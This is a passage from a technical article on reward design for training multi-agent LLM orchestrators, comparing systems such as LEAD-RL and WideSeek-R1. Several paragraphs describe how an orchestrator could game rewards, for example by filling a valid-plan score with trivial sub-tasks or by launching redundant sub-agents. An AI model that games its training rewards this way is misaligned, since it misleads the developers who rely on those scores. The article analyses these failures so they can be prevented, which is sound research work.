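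Each decision receives separate scores for later successes, cost compared with alternatives from the same point, and whether the output is complete and executable. The success score depends partly on the number of attempts, so a decision that led to one success in one attempt scores 0.83, while one that led to four successes in four attempts scores 0.996.

Replacing the branches with independent full attempts lowered average performance from 52.3 to 48.8 on mathematics, from 66.5 to 62.3 on simulated household and shopping tasks, and from 14.2 to 10.0 on research questions. Each branch repeats only the later part of an attempt, so branching need not make training slow. Training took 36.2 hours, compared with 40.6 for AgentFlow, a rival system that runs every attempt in full. But branching can't be used to measure the value of a choice that the orchestrator never makes. If the orchestrator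 always plans one worker, every branch will have one worker, and there will be no branches with several workers to compare them with.

The score for complete plans resembles a completion reward, but it applies to the plan rather than the work. A plan scores 1 if it has every required field, its dependencies contain no loops, it names only available workers, and running it produces a result for the milestone; otherwise it scores 0. The share of executable plans was 95.4% with this reward and 60.4% without it.

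An orchestrator could satisfy all these conditions with a useless plan. For example, it could ask one worker to name a country's capital, which is a well-formed sub-task and easy to run. Even failed sub-tasks may pass, because the model is prompted to note what is missing and work with what it has when it summarises a milestone. The score is therefore weak evidence that a plan was useful.

Farming the score for valid plans would still gain very little. A plan with 20 workers earns the same score of 1 as a plan with one, so adding workers doesn't raise it. This score also has a tenth of the weight of the success score, and training compares each plan with others for the same task. If 95.4% of those plans pass, a valid plan gets an advantage of about 0.02 from this score after weighting, while an invalid one gets about −0.46, so the score mainly penalizes invalid plans. Adding milestones with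 trivial plans would also raise the cost of the decisions that led to them.

The more plausible side effect is a preference for simple plans, because a one-step plan can't contain a loop. This preference doesn't appear to be strong, since 16.7% to 40.4% of worker calls ran in parallel, depending on the benchmark. However, the orchestrator's prompt includes an instruction to prefer parallelism, so the reward alone doesn't explain these figures.

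### WideSeek-R1: one score for every agent

Xu and colleagues chose a much simpler approach for WideSeek-R1, their table-filling system. Every agent in an attempt receives the same advantage, partly because they worry that complex credit assignment "may lead to reward hacking". The reward for an attempt with valid formatting is

item F1 + 0.10 for a valid table + 0.05 for using the browser − up to 0.10 for excessive length

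Attempts with invalid formatting earn nothing. Item F1 dominates the reward, but there is also a 0.05 browser bonus, which only a sub-agent can earn because the lead agent has no browser. The bonus therefore acts as a small reward for spawning, given once per attempt however many sub-agents the lead agent launches.

The results for models with 4 billion parameters were strong:

| System | Item F1 on WideSearch | Average sub-agent calls |
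|---|---|---|
| Single agent, trained | 28.1% | None |
| Team, untrained | 31.2% | 7.2 |
| Team, trained | 40.0% | 14.1 |

Training doubled the number of sub-agent calls and raised the total number of turns from 23.2 to 91.0, so rewarding the result can increase delegation when delegation helps. The extra workers probably contributed, because the trained team kept improving as the number of parallel workers rose to ten, but Xu and colleagues don't measure how many calls were redundant. Training this small model took about 3,000 H100 GPU-hours.

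Xu and colleagues also describe a "common failure mode" in which the lead agent keeps launching sub-agents without improving the answer. This is close to spurious parallelism, and it can apparently arise even without a bonus for each launch. To counter it, they average the update over all the agents in an attempt, so that attempts with many workers don't dominate training. They don't report a comparison with and without this averaging.

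The averaging weakens the correction to a lead agent that launches too many sub-agents. The lead agent's own text accounts for half of the update in an attempt with one sub-agent but only a twentieth in an attempt with 19, so if launching 19 was a mistake, the correction is a tenth as strong. LEAD-RL avoids this by dividing only the sub-agents' part of the update and leaving the lead agent's at full strength.

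WideSeek-R1 also has a rough filter for failed sub-agents. If the final answer has valid formatting, training ignores any sub-agent that exceeded its turn or context limits. A sub-agent that never finished therefore isn't rewarded for a good table, but it isn't penalized for a bad one either. Composer similarly went unpenalized for invalid tool calls when its developers discarded them.

### Outcome-only reward or auxiliary rewards

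Rewarding only the final result leaves the orchestrator less to game. If launches and completions carry no reward, spawning 20 sub-agents to name capitals gains it nothing unless they improve the answer. Developers also don't have to balance the weights of extra rewards or set a schedule for phasing them out.

But such a reward doesn't penalize workers that earn nothing. The useful split scores 0.70 with or without 16 trivial workers, and both LEAD-RL's late rise in critical steps and the repeated launches that Xu and colleagues describe appeared without a large bonus. A penalty on calls or tokens, like those in IAPO, COLLATOR and E³-Orch, addresses this waste more directly than a completion reward can, as long as it isn't large enough to make working alone the better choice.

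The argument for auxiliary rewards is that an outcome reward alone can lead to serial collapse early in training. AsyncThink provides the clearest measured example. When trained without a concurrency reward, it used barely more than one thread on one set of mathematics problems.

The outcome-based systems don't refute this argument, because most of them give the orchestrator little chance to work alone. WideSeek-R1's lead agent can't search the web, and the orchestrators in COLLATOR, E³-Orch and IAPO leave the work itself to other agents. Only LEAD-RL's orchestrator can do the research itself, like the one in *Kimi K2.5*, but LEAD-RL's had already learned from supervised examples. These systems show that a reward based mainly on results can improve delegation that is already happening, but not that it can establish delegation in an orchestrator that tends to work alone.

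Zhang describes a trade-off between detailed rewards and detailed credit. Developers can reward intermediate events, such as launching a sub-agent or finishing a sub-task, or reward only the result and work harder to trace it back to individual decisions. A faulty spawn reward can make a useless team score higher than a useful one, whereas a faulty judge in LEAD-RL can misdirect a sub-agent's update but can't make a wrong final answer score higher than a right one.

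### Starting from supervised examples

Supervised examples of good delegation change the problem that the spawn reward is meant to solve. They make the model delegate more often, so training can compare delegated attempts with solo ones. If a model delegates in half of its attempts, 87.5% of groups of four contain both kinds.

Examples can also make delegation more successful, which matters more. Suppose they raise the early success rate of splitting in the running example from 50% to 65%, above the 60% for working alone. The task reward then favours splitting, so no bonus is needed. If they raise it only to 55%, the model will delegate often at first, but reinforcement learning will teach it to stop.

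In Wu and colleagues' experiments, supervised training produced most of the improvement in accuracy, and reinforcement learning with LEAD-RL mainly shortened the work. With sub-agents, the base model answered 58.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly, the supervised version 72.5%, and the final version, after reinforcement learning, 73.5%.

Chen and colleagues tested the supervised stage separately, using 500 example plans that a 32-billion-parameter model had written for their 7-billion-parameter orchestrator.

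| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 46.2% | 4.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48.5% | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| Supervised examples only | 72.9% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Supervised examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.1% | 93.4% | 85.4% |

Reinforcement learning alone never matched supervised training on the 500 examples. This may be partly because the examples taught the model to write plans in the required format, in which case the gap overstates how much they taught it about dividing work. The supervised model still did worse than the best single-agent method on each benchmark, and only combining supervised training with reinforcement learning beat that method.

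A model that learns to branch from supervised examples may lose the habit in later training. In Parallel-R1, training that rewarded only accuracy removed most of the branching that the Unseen model had learned from worked examples. Supervised examples may also teach habits that aren't worth keeping, because plans copied from another orchestrator may include unnecessary workers.

Developers can check whether they need a spawn reward by measuring success with and without sub-agents after the supervised stage. If the model already does better with sub-agents on tasks that suit delegation, a bonus adds little benefit and a risk that the model will farm it. If the model does worse with them, developers can add better examples before trying a bonus. Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger orchestrator to copy, but they can collect their own model's successful attempts at delegation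 and check that the sub-agents did something useful.
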